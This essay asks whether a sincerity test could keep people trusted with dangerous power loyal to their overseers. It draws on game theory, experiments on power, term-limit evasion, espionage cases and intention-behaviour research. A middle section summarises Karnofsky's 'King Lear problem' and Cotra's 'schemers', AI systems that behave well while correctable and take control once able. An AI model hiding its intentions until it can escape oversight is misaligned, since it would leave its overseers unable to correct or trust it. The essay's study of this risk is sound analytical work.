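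Imperfect machines would make bluffing easier. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (2024), Leonard Wapner replaces the scanner with a lie detector that sometimes errs, and puts current estimates of lie detectors' accuracy at 70% to 80%. If a detector caught 75% of lies, a candidate who did not intend to keep her promise could lie and pass one time in four.

### Beliefs and dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Morals by Agreement*. He distinguishes people who break agreements whenever they would gain by it from "constrained maximisers", who keep fair agreements with others of the same kind even when they would gain more by breaking them. If people can tell the two kinds apart, they will make agreements only with constrained maximisers. As Duncan MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, the argument is that it is rational to acquire the disposition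 to keep such agreements because it brings the best results a person can get in practice, and that once she has it, it is rational to act on it.

Suppose two people get 2 each if they make an agreement and both keep it, and 1 each if they make no agreement. If only one of them keeps an agreement, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. If everyone's disposition is visible, promise-breakers never find a partner and always get 1, while promise-keepers get 2 whenever they meet each other.

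Gauthier claims only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not perfectly. Suppose half the population are promise-keepers and half are promise-breakers. When two promise-keepers meet, they recognise each other with probability p. When a promise-breaker meets a promise-keeper, the promise-breaker takes advantage with probability q. Promise-keepers then average 1 + p/2 − q/2, and promise-breakers average 1 + q, so promise-keepers do better if p is more than three times q. A perfect reader of dispositions would make p equal to 1 and q equal to 0, so candidates would have good reason to become people who really would hand over the file.

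Philosophers have attacked both steps. Jordan Howard Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, criticises Gauthier's case even as it applies to completely transparent people. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are too translucent to fake a disposition, and that having one may benefit them. He denies that this makes it rational to act on the disposition. He imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One becomes disposed to carry out his threats, so that he can enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. That disposition might be useful, but if the other person ignored the threat, exploding the bomb would still be senseless.

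If Parfit is right, a very intelligent Ruth may notice that her disposition to keep promises has already brought her every benefit it could, and that keeping them now would only make her worse off. Whether she then drops the disposition depends on whether she is able to. As *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* points out, Gauthier doesn't specify how people would acquire it. Someone who can become a promise-keeper because it benefits them may be able to stop when it no longer does. The disposition is beneficial only while other people can see it and refuse to deal with those who lack it, so to keep it worthwhile for Ruth, the board would have to go on testing her and keep control of something she needs.

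Even a genuine constrained maximiser might not obey the board, because she keeps her promises only to people who are disposed to do the same. If Ruth decided that the board had broken its side of the agreement by dealing with a reckless government, she could withhold the file without acting out of character.

Gauthier's argument also requires a machine that can detect dispositions, meaning what a person would actually do in a given situation. A lie detector would show only whether a candidate believes that she is a constrained maximiser. Kavka's scanner would detect her present intention, but even a genuine intention can lapse when her reasons change. To detect Ruth's disposition, the machine would have to establish how her brain, once altered by enhancement, would respond to a situation that hasn't happened yet.

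Gauthier describes an incentive for people to become promise-keepers. If others can judge them only with a lie detector, the incentive is instead to believe that they are promise-keepers. A similar incentive made the Munich contestants more confident in their test results.

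## How gaining power changes what people do

In the worked example, Ruth's conscience carried the same weight when she broke her promise as when she made it, and only her circumstances had changed. In real people, power may also change what they care about, or bring out something that neither they nor anyone else had noticed before.

Holden Karnofsky describes this difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. If AI systems behave well while people can still modify them or shut them down, that is little evidence of what they would do once they could take control permanently, and nobody can safely test this by giving them the chance. Karnofsky contrasts this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed its engines to switch on their emission controls only during laboratory tests, but regulators could still test the cars on the road.

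He calls it the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who hands his kingdom to two daughters who seem devoted to him, then learns that they aren't once they rule it. The same problem arises with Ruth, who earned her good record as a junior biologist, when other people could overrule her.

Before dividing his kingdom, Lear held a sort of test by asking each daughter to say how much she loved him. Goneril and Regan made grand speeches, while Cordelia, who did love him, refused to compete and lost her share. A perfect lie detector would have saved him, because Goneril and Regan didn't mean what they said. But Karnofsky's description also covers an AI that is "(actually) well-behaved" while others are in control. The human equivalent is a daughter who would pass the lie detector because she adores her father on the day he abdicates, but who can't bear him or his hundred knights two years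 later.

Karnofsky suggests that if researchers could be sure that AIs never deceived them, they could simply ask a system whether it would disempower humans if it had the opportunity. A person asked this kind of question can only give a forecast, and people's forecasts of their own conduct tend to be too flattering. Karnofsky also uses AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The applicants are "saints" who want to help, "sycophants" who want to please the child in the short run, and "schemers" who want the money. A lie detector would expose most of the sycophants and schemers, but not a saint who will become a schemer after five years in the job.

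*Truth and Advantage*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes a change that doesn't fit the Lear story. An AI that isn't waiting for an opportunity to turn on people may get better at reasoning until it discovers an inconvenient truth. Power can have this effect on people too, because it brings information. Once Ruth is senior enough to sit in on the board's meetings, she may learn that its members are more careless than she had thought, and change her mind for that reason.

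### Whether power changes people or exposes them

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis tested whether power changes people. He had students supervise workers in another building who, unknown to the students, didn't exist. Some students could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while others could only give instructions. The students with these powers tried to influence the workers more often and thought less of their work. They also credited the workers' efforts to their own orders and were less interested in meeting them socially.

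In Kipnis's account, using power causes the change. A supervisor who sees people do as she tells them concludes that she is the reason they work well, and her opinion of them falls. Ruth could likewise come to see the board as people who wait to hear what she has found, after six years in which her colleagues' best results have come from following her suggestions.

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a more general mechanism in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They argued that people with power meet more rewards and less interference, so they pay more attention to what they want and hesitate less to act on it, while people without power watch for threats and hold themselves back. If this is right, some of a junior biologist's apparent willingness to defer is caution that anyone would show in a junior post.

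Acting with less hesitation would also let a generous person be more generous, which leads to the view that power exposes what people were already like. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested this view in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), using a measure of "moral identity", or how central being a moral person is to someone's picture of themselves. In one experiment, students wrote about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each then took up to ten points from a shared pool, knowing that the more people took, the less would be left for everyone. Among students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points on average, and those with a strong one took about 5.5. In a survey of working adults, power was also associated with more self-interest among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

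If power changes people, a candidate's sincere answer can be true when she gives it and false later. Testing her again each time she gains power might catch the change.

If power reveals what people were already like, candidates who turn disloyal after gaining it gave a false answer when they said they would stay loyal. A sincerity detector catches those who knew how they would use power and lied about it, but those who didn't know will pass however often selectors test them. It would be better to give candidates some real power early and watch what they do with it, though this works only if people behave similarly with a little power and with a lot.

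If people in high positions behave badly, it's hard to tell from the records of ordinary organisations whether power changed them or whether people who would behave badly are keener to reach high positions. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to assign power at random.

### Feeling powerful and having power

In many experiments on power, researchers ask people to remember or imagine having power, rather than giving them any, and then measure how they behave. Psychologists call this priming. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) lists the weaknesses of this approach: remembering power may differ from having it, participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, and the stakes are low or imaginary.

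Some of the results have also failed to replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people primed with power were worse at taking other people's perspectives, and this became a standard explanation of why the powerful mistreat others. A large project called Many Labs 3 repeated one of those experiments at about twenty universities and online, and found practically no effect. Another well-known study claimed that holding an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes raises testosterone and makes people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2015 with 200 people, nearly five times as many as in the original. People who held the pose said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking didn't change.

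These failures show that writing or posing for a few minutes is a poor substitute for power, not that power has no effect on people. They still weaken both views. Much of the evidence that power makes people self-absorbed came from priming. The experiment by DeCelles and her colleagues also used priming, and their survey can't show what caused what. The best evidence comes from experiments in which participants had real control over something that other people wanted.

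### Leaders with real money to take

Bendahan and colleagues ran two such experiments at a Swiss business school. In the first, they randomly appointed 162 of 478 students as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much money they and their followers, who were sitting in the same room, would receive. Leaving things as they were gave the leader slightly more than each follower. A generous option took 10 points from the leader and gave each follower 20, leaving everyone with the same amount. A selfish option gave the leader 50 points and took 60 from the followers in total, which made the group poorer overall.

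The researchers varied power in two ways. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and reduced their followers' points by 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option, including the fourth.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues think that power did this by weakening the pull of conscience. In a simplified form of their model, a leader who takes x points more than people consider fair gets

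net benefit = x − θx

where θ (theta) is how bad she feels about each unfair point. If θ is below 1, every extra point is worth taking and she takes as many as she can. If it is above 1, she takes none. The size of the biggest option makes no difference to whether she is selfish, so if power left θ alone, adding the fourth option should not have made any more leaders selfish. Among leaders with one follower, the share rose from 39% to 59%, which in this model means that power lowered θ.

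But guilt may not grow with the number of points a person takes. Suppose treating others unfairly makes a leader as uncomfortable as losing 100 points would, however much she takes. She will refuse a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150, even if power hasn't changed her. A fixed amount of guilt can't explain what happened when leaders got more followers, because the selfish option still gained them only 50 points. But the loss to each follower also shrank from 60 points to 20, and the researchers concede that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person.

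A leader like Ruth might refuse every small abuse of her position for years and honestly conclude that she is incorruptible, when nobody has yet offered her enough to tempt her.

### Breaking a rule one has just endorsed

The second experiment is closer to the selectors' problem because, before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants which option a "responsible leader" should choose. About 81% said the standard option, 16% the generous one and 3% the selfish one. The researchers then announced these results to everybody, so each leader knew both what the group expected and how they themselves had answered.

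Each of the 168 leaders played three stages of five rounds. In the first stage, they all had one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and in the third they also gained the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

Nearly all the leaders had said that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Of those who had said so but gained no power, 53% still chose it at least once in the last two stages, even with only one follower and a modest reward. Gaining power raised the proportion to 81%.

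Leaders who gained power also became more selfish as it grew. The estimated chance that they would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at the start, 25% with more followers and 39% once the very selfish option was available. For the other leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%. The increase from 20% to 25% could easily be chance, and most of the rise came when the largest gain became available. That fits the leader who refuses 50 points but accepts 150 at least as well as one whose conscience is weakening.

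Bendahan and colleagues had expected honesty to protect people from the effects of power. Several weeks earlier, the participants had completed a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. Those with higher scores chose selfishly less often at the start, but power made their conduct worse by about as much as it did everyone else's. More honest leaders presumably still ended up less selfish, since they started out less selfish and worsened by about the same amount. But they did not stay at the level they had shown before they had power, so selectors who relied on that level would be too optimistic about everyone.

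In an experiment with 168 students, gaining power made leaders more selfish whether their testosterone was high or low, but the effect was more than twice as strong among those with high levels. Mead (2018) proposed that this happens because power increases narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement and a readiness to exploit people, and does so most in people with high testosterone. This is too little evidence to justify selecting candidates by hormone level, but it suggests that both views are partly right, and that power affects people in general but some much more than others.

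The paper concludes that honest people "rather easily changed their moral perspectives once they got a taste of power." The experiment shows that their conduct changed, but not that their moral views did. Bendahan and colleagues asked what a responsible leader should do only before the game, so the leaders may have still believed the standard option was right while choosing the selfish one. In that case, they would have passed a lie detector test about their values between rounds, but not one about what they had just done.

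The students said only what a responsible leader should do, which is weaker than promising to do it, and nobody checked whether they meant it. They were playing for sums averaging about $59 and could not be caught. A candidate who has made a solemn commitment about a dangerous technology has more reason to keep it, but also far more to gain by breaking it.

### Becoming a manager

Laboratory experiments give people power for only an hour or so. In *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (2021), Wen-Dong Li and colleagues looked for slower changes in two studies that followed employees over time, comparing those who moved into a leadership role with similar employees who did not. The new leaders became somewhat more conscientious (organised, hard-working and dependable), apparently because the job demanded more of them.

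This is a useful reminder that power does not always make people worse. Most people who gain power do so through a job, with duties and a superior who notices whether they carry them out. Ruth would be in that position in the early years, and the work might well make her more reliable.

But conscientious people can be devoted to the wrong thing. If six years of responsibility make Ruth more dutiful towards the project, she may feel bound to protect it from a board she thinks is about to ruin it. In the second Swiss experiment, more conscientious leaders became selfish faster than others, though Bendahan and colleagues hesitate to interpret this because the calculation pooled leaders with and without extra power. New managers also still answer to someone, so the studies don't show what happens to people who no longer do.

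### Presidents who reach their last term

Many heads of state must give up power on a fixed date. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by Mila Versteeg and colleagues, covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their final term tried to stay in power. Outside the world's strongest democracies, the share who tried was about half.

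Most presidents who reached their term limit left without trying to stay, which is a better record than a reader of the news might expect but a poor one for a constitutional rule. About two thirds of those who tried to stay succeeded.

The difference between strong and weak democracies suggests that restraints matter. Presidents in strong democracies may also be better people, since those countries choose their leaders differently. But they know that courts, parties and voters are likely to stop them, while a president in a weak democracy may control all three. Ruth would have to keep her promise to the board in conditions more like those of a weak democracy, since by then nobody could replace her.

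None of the presidents who tried to stay simply ignored the constitution. Two thirds of them tried to amend it. Others brought in a new constitution and claimed that it restarted their term count, persuaded judges to interpret the limit away, installed a successor they could control, or postponed elections because of an emergency. In Russia, Vladimir Putin had Dmitry Medvedev hold the presidency for him.

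This affects how an examiner should word questions. A president who goes on to rule for life could sincerely answer yes to "Will you respect the constitution?" if he expects to change the constitution first. Ruth could likewise honestly agree to follow the board's rules and later persuade the board to adopt rules she thinks are better. She is cleverer than its members, so she would probably win the argument, and she might be right. A safer question would be whether she would hand over the file under today's rules, even if she could get them changed.

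Courts rarely stopped presidents' attempts to stay in office. The survey found only one clear case, in which Colombia's Constitutional Court prevented Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term. Courts helped in 30% of the cases where the president managed to stay. Most failed attempts met large-scale popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the parliament. This is discouraging for a board that relies on its lawyers to hold Ruth to her word. Resistance would have to come from the rest of the project's staff, who could resist her only if they could run the project without her.

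In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if they can hope to return to office later. They therefore doubt that the US rule, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, is the best model. In the keep-or-break example, a president who can return has less to gain by breaking the rule. Similarly, Ruth might find it easier to send a file she disagreed about if sending it didn't end her influence over what happened next.

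### Promises to leave

Presidents inherit their term limits, but in the 1990s many candidates for Congress voluntarily pledged to serve only a few terms. After a constitutional amendment to limit the terms of all members of Congress failed in the House of Representatives in 1995, only the voters and the politicians' own sense of honour could hold them to these pledges.

In 1994 George Nethercutt of Washington State promised to serve only three terms in the House. The promise suited his campaign against Tom Foley, the Speaker of the House, who had challenged the state's term limits in court. Nethercutt won, served three terms, then said he had changed his mind and ran again in 2000. Marty Meehan of Massachusetts and Scott McInnis of Colorado also ran again that year, although each had promised to leave after four terms. All three were re-elected, so the penalty for breaking their word was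 small. A seat in Congress also becomes more valuable with time because long-serving members gain influence, and a newcomer may not appreciate this when promising to give the seat up.

Tom Coburn of Oklahoma made the same kind of promise and left the House after three terms. He was later elected to the Senate, promised to serve no more than two terms, and left before the second was over. Several of his colleagues from 1994 also left when they had promised to. These are only the well-known cases, so they don't show how often such pledges are kept, but they do show that people who made nearly identical pledges in the same years did opposite things.

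A few people have given up great power, as they said they would. When George Washington took command of the American army in 1775, he told New York's provincial congress that he would be glad to return to private life once the country's liberty was secure, and he resigned his commission in 1783. Nelson Mandela said that he would serve one term as president of South Africa, and he stepped down in 1999. In Nigeria, General Abdulsalami Abubakar came to power in 1998 after a dictator died, promised to hand over to an elected government, and did so within a year.

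None of them had an entirely free choice. Mandela was 80, and Abubakar faced a country tired of military rule. But each could probably have stayed longer, as others in similar positions have, so power doesn't corrupt everyone into breaking a promise to leave. It is much harder to say what selectors could have seen beforehand that set these men apart.

Olusegun Obasanjo, who took over from Abubakar, shows how uncertain even a good record can be. As military ruler, he had handed Nigeria to an elected government in 1979, as the army had promised. In 2006, near the end of his second term as elected president, his allies tried to change the constitution to allow him a third, but the Senate rejected the change. Obasanjo has denied that he wanted a third term. If he did, then having given up control of the country once did not mean he would want to do so again.

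Nobody measured whether these people were sincere when they made their promises. Nethercutt may have meant his in 1994, or he may have thought it was a useful slogan. Some of the presidents who tried to stay may have planned to from their first day in office, and a perfect lie detector would have caught them. The records therefore show how often people in general leave power when they are supposed to, but not how often sincere people do.

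### When spies decide to spy

Governments that hire people for secret work have long faced a smaller version of the selectors' problem. They investigate applicants, sometimes with a polygraph, which is an unreliable lie detector, and then give them access they could misuse. A perfect lie detector would nearly solve this problem if most spies already intended to spy when they applied, but it would help much less if most formed that intention later.

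The fullest public record is a series of studies of Americans who committed espionage or related offences, by Katherine Herbig and others for a research centre of the US Department of Defense. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 of them. When their offences began, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Twelve of the 62 previously had access, since they used secrets they remembered or had kept. So at least 150 of the 209 had been trusted with classified information at some point.

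These figures record when the spying began, which may be long after the person decided to spy. Still, people who take a job in order to spy would probably start soon after getting access, but 131 of the 209 were 30 or older when they began, and half of those who began after 1990 were 40 or older. This fits Charney's judgement in *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014) that an organisation occasionally hires someone hiding an intention to spy, but more commonly hires someone whose circumstances later make spying attractive.

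The Washington Times (2008) reported that, in an earlier study by Herbig, nine of the 11 most recent spies had clearances, and three of those nine had concealed parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. A reliable detector would have stopped those three if they had simply been asked whether everything on their application was true. The other six may have had nothing to hide at that stage. Herbig considered 11 cases too few to show a trend.

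A perfect detector would have caught Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, who both spied for Cuba, on the question "Are you working for a foreign government?", whatever training they had. Cuban intelligence recruited Montes through a fellow student, Marta Velazquez, while Montes was studying part time in Washington. In 1985 the two women travelled secretly to Cuba, where their training included practice polygraph tests to help them pass real ones. Montes became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for about 17 years. Myers was recruited before he had any secrets to give, and his recruiter told him to look for a job that would provide them.

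Benjamin Bishop would have passed a test of sincere loyalty for most of his life. He was a retired lieutenant colonel in the US Army, working as a contractor at the Pacific Command in Hawaii with one of the highest clearances. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference. They became lovers, she asked for help with her research, and he began taking classified documents home to answer her questions. Eventually he told her about nuclear war plans and missile defences. A court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

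A sincerity test would have found Bishop loyal when he received his clearance, and quite possibly he was. He might even have passed one after he began passing secrets to his lover, if the examiner had asked only whether he meant to harm his country. His lawyer said that he had made an error of judgement out of love and had not intended to harm the United States. But Bishop had also changed his lover's name to a man's on the forms for reporting foreign contacts. A perfect detector would have exposed this if someone had asked him that week whether everything on the forms was true.

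The record of cleared employees is partly reassuring. Millions of Americans have held clearances since 1947, and even if investigators have missed many spies, the great majority seem to have kept their word. But they faced long prison sentences for breaking it, and few ever had a secret worth as much as Ruth's. According to Herbig, espionage requires an opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, and the failure of both internal and external restraints. With a perfect detector, selectors could learn on the day of the test whether Ruth has had the idea and what she thinks of it. But they would give her the opportunity by enhancing her, and her growing importance to the project would erode the external restraints over the following years.

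## From sincere intention to action

Suppose power doesn't change Ruth. On the morning of the board's vote she still means to send the design, but by evening she hasn't sent it. Psychologists call the difference between what people intend to do and what they do the intention–behaviour gap. They have studied it mainly through health habits such as exercise, because it is easy to ask people whether they intend to exercise next month and then whether they did.

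Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe intentions as instructions that people give themselves. An examiner who asks Ruth "Do you intend to hand over the results?" is therefore asking about her current state of mind, which is what a perfect lie detector is best at checking. How well her answer predicts whether she will hand them over depends on how often people carry out such instructions.

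### How large the gap is

Most researchers ask people how strongly they intend to do something, wait, and then correlate their answers with what they did. Sheeran (2002) pooled 422 studies and found a correlation of 0.53. Conner and Norman (2025) pooled 465 studies in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* and found 0.42. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 participants, though single studies ranged from 0.04 to 0.77. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in behavior that goes along with variation in intention, which is 28% for 0.53 and 17% for 0.41.

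Some of the correlation between intention and action comes from people who intend to carry on doing what they already do. In the 239 studies that allowed for past behaviour, Conner and Norman found that the correlation fell to 0.22. That figure is probably the better guide to Ruth, because she has never done anything like handing over a world-changing design.

The correlation between intention and behavior doesn't measure how many people do what they intend. If everyone in a group ran exactly half as often as they meant to, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although nobody ran as often as they intended. Researchers also can't calculate a correlation unless people's intentions differ. If selectors accepted only candidates who firmly intended to obey, those candidates' intentions would be nearly identical, so selectors could learn very little from them about which candidates would obey.

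To find out whether intentions cause behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments in which people randomly assigned to a treatment formed stronger intentions than a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Suppose that half of an untreated group intends to exercise and half does exercise. If both intention and behaviour follow a bell curve, changes of this size would mean that about 75% of the treated group intends to exercise and about 64% does.

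Even the 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions. Conner and Norman point out that in 15 other experiments the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Such treatments must also work in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident that they can carry out the behaviour. In 11 experiments on exercise, intention rose by 0.45 but behaviour changed by only 0.15.

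Sheeran's third way of measuring the gap is to sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, did this for 3,899 people in ten studies of exercise.

| | Exercised enough | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

Of the whole sample, 78% intended to exercise and 36% intended to but did not, so 46% of those who intended to exercise failed to do so. In a 2023 update with 29,600 people, the figure was 47.6%. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports that a median of 47% of intenders failed to act across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. Only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway.

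The common claim that people carry out only half of their good intentions comes from these figures, but the figures count people who reached a standard, not intentions carried out. Rhodes and de Bruijn used public health guidelines as the standard, so someone who meant to meet them and fell one session short counts the same as someone who did no exercise. The size of the gap also depends on who counts as intending. In *From Intention to Enactment*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,670 Chinese students to rate their intention to exercise regularly on a six-point scale. Among those who averaged 4 or more, 35.5% said two weeks later that they weren't exercising regularly. The share was 17.7% among those who averaged 5 or more and 39.9% among those who averaged above 3.5.

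The table also combines two kinds of failure that matter differently to selectors. It compares an intention on one date with conduct on a later one, so a student who changed his mind after a week and a student who kept meaning to exercise but never did both count as intenders who didn't act. In the terms used for Ruth, the first student's commitment didn't persist, while the second student's persisted but he didn't enact it. The estimate of nearly half therefore covers both failures, and the share of people who still intend to act when the time comes but don't must be smaller.

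### Why people who mean it don't act

Prestwich and colleagues suspect that people fail to act on their intentions because they lack the ability or opportunity, because other aims push the intention out of mind, or because they never worked out when and how they would act on it. In one study, 70% of those who had intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer but hadn't done so said they had forgotten. In another, 45% of those who hadn't exercised as they intended said they had been too busy.

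Ruth won't forget a vote on the most powerful technology in the world. But she also promised to hand over every result, and most of the results over six years will be minor. Somebody has to write each one up so that the board's advisers can follow it, and this dull work competes with the research. Ruth could fall months behind without ever deciding to withhold anything. By the time of the vote, both she and the board would be used to the board not seeing everything.

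Ruth might also avoid finding out how far behind she was. Sheeran and Webb describe an "ostrich problem", in which people don't check their progress towards a goal because they want to keep thinking well of themselves. Few people regularly look at their bank balance or keep track of what they eat. If an examiner asked Ruth whether she was keeping her promise, she might sincerely say yes. It would be better to ask how many of last month's results she hadn't sent, because she would have to give a number or admit that she didn't know.

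Some people have second thoughts at the moment of acting. Sheeran and Webb say this can happen when people are ambivalent, when they failed to foresee how they would feel, or when a tempting alternative leads them to justify indulging themselves. Ruth would have an unusually good justification, because she thinks the government that would receive the design is reckless. She could keep her intention to obey the board and still decide that this case was an exception, or that it would be wiser to send the file next week.

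### Strong and stable intentions

Some intentions are much more reliable than others. In *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, Conner and Norman (2022) attribute this to differences in intention strength. People with a strong intention keep it over time, resist attempts to change it, interpret information in ways that favour the intended act, and are more likely to do what they intend. They think these features are connected, and that stability over time largely explains the others.

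Researchers measure the stability of an intention by asking people the same question on two or more occasions and seeing how much their answers change. Across seven studies of exercise, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with unstable ones, so intention accounted for 36% of the variation in behaviour in the first group and 7% in the second. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) also lists stability among the factors that strengthen the link between intention and exercise, and reports that it made a significant difference in ten of the 13 tests reviewed.

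Sheeran and Webb report that the stability of an intention is a better guide to action than a person's certainty that they won't change their mind. A perfect detector could confirm in a minute that Ruth feels certain, but selectors would have to question her again months later to learn whether her intention is stable.

They might not have to wait very long, however. In one study of healthy eating that Conner and Norman cite, intentions that had stayed the same over six months were better predictors of how people's diets changed, up to six years later. Ruth's test and the vote are also six years apart, so this is some of the most encouraging evidence for the selectors. But the study's participants presumably didn't gain sole control of a valuable technology during it.

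People are also more likely to carry out an intention that comes from their own view of the act than one that comes from social pressure. The same is true if they feel morally obliged to act, expect to regret not acting, or see the act as part of who they are. A candidate who believes that nobody should hold unchecked power is therefore a better choice than one who agrees to oversight because the project expects it. An examiner could ask candidates why they would defer, although people are often wrong about their own reasons.

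Sheeran and Webb mention a finding that people who form an intention partly in order to be a certain kind of person become less likely to carry it out when others notice it. The explanation is that they already feel they are that kind of person, so they no longer need to prove it. Announcing the test results could have this effect. If colleagues treated Ruth as a proven guardian of the project from the day she passed, she might feel that she had already shown her loyalty.

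A strong intention also has a drawback. If Ruth were determined to obey the board, she might overlook signs that it was making a terrible mistake. Selectors who worry mainly about a power grab may accept this drawback, but they would be choosing people who are slower to notice when obedience is wrong.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing people whose intentions happened to be stable with people whose intentions weren't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people with steady intentions may lead steadier lives. Conner and Norman call for experiments that strengthen intentions and measure what people then do.

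Deciding in advance exactly when and how to act is a simple technique with better experimental support. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, which take the form "If this happens, I will do that". In one experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, participants had a coupon to collect from a nearby room. Half planned how they would collect it, and the others planned how they would spend it. In the first group 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% in the second. Han and colleagues likewise found that students who had planned when, where and how often to exercise were more likely to exercise, while plans for dealing with obstacles made no separate difference.

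Ruth could resolve that if the board votes to share the file, she will send it before leaving the room, so that she has no evening alone in which to put it off. Such a plan should help someone who dithers or puts off unpleasant tasks. It would help less with someone who has come to believe that she ought not to send the file, and nobody can plan specifically for a situation they haven't thought of.

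### Watching an intention from day to day

Asking people about an intention on only two occasions can miss many changes in between. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the cross‐section* that psychologists should study the gap between intention and action as a process that unfolds within one person over time. Most studies compare different people on one or two dates, and a pattern found across a group may not hold for anyone in it. For example, people with stronger intentions may exercise more on average, even if one person in the group runs from habit in weeks when she doesn't feel like it and another stays at home in weeks when he is most determined.

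Studies that question people every day support part of this argument. In one, about half of the variation in intentions to exercise came from day-to-day changes within the same person rather than differences between people, and in another it was 71%. Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking people every day from Monday whether they intend to go to a fitness class this Friday, and then recording whether they went, instead of asking whether they intend to go regularly over the next six months. Researchers could then see whether a person's intention strengthened, faded or swung back and forth before the class.

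Their paper makes an argument about method, and nearly all of its evidence comes from exercise. A person's desire to go to the gym depends on tiredness and the weather, and it probably varies more than a commitment she regards as the most important of her life. Even so, the argument limits what selectors can learn from averages. The 47% gap is a figure for a group, and Ruth's own chance of acting on her intention could be far higher or lower.

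Variation in her resolve matters more when she can't undo a lapse. If she can't face sending the file on Tuesday, she can still send it on Wednesday, so her usual state of mind matters most. But she can't take back a copy she gives to an outsider, so a single bad evening is enough. Suppose her resolve gives way on one day in a thousand, independently of other days. Over six years, or about 2,200 days, the chance that it gives way at least once is 1 − 0.999^2200, or about 89%. The real risk would be lower, because she would also need an opportunity on the same day, and bad days probably come in runs. Still, her sincere answer on an ordinary day is weak evidence of what she would do on her worst day.

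### When loyalty means doing nothing

Almost all of these studies concern actions that take effort, such as exercising, eating healthily and getting tested for cancer. But loyalty often means not doing something. An engineer is loyal if she doesn't copy the code, leak the plans or help the project's head seize power, and on most days that takes no effort.

This could make a sincerity test much more useful than the gap suggests. Suppose the behaviour is betrayal. A candidate who truthfully says she doesn't intend to betray the project is then like the people who didn't intend to exercise, few of whom exercised. The median share of non-intenders who acted anyway was 7%, while 47% of intenders failed to act. Neither figure measures how often people betray their employers, but the contrast suggests that lacking an intention may predict conduct better than having one.

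Non-intenders are less reliably inactive than the older studies suggest, though. In the exercise table, 23 in every hundred people didn't intend to exercise, and two of those 23, about 9%, did so anyway. Among the students in Han and colleagues' study, a quarter of the non-intenders were exercising regularly. Some of them may have had an established routine, or friends who took them along. Others may have had weak intentions that fell just below the cutoff. People can do something regularly without much intention to do it when their surroundings make it easy.

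People rarely take up exercise without intending to, because it requires time, effort and some planning. Likewise, the head of a project who wanted to take over a country would have to recruit accomplices, hide what he was doing and prepare for resistance, and he couldn't do all that without forming the intention at some point. From then on, a perfect detector could expose him. Such a detector is therefore well suited to catching the betrayal that selectors fear most, provided that someone with the authority to test him does so in time.

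Other betrayals need only an opportunity. Benjamin Bishop, the contractor who passed nuclear secrets to his lover, seems to have started by helping her with her research. An employee can leak a secret in a single sentence over dinner. Ruth can withhold the file, and so break her promise, simply by going home.

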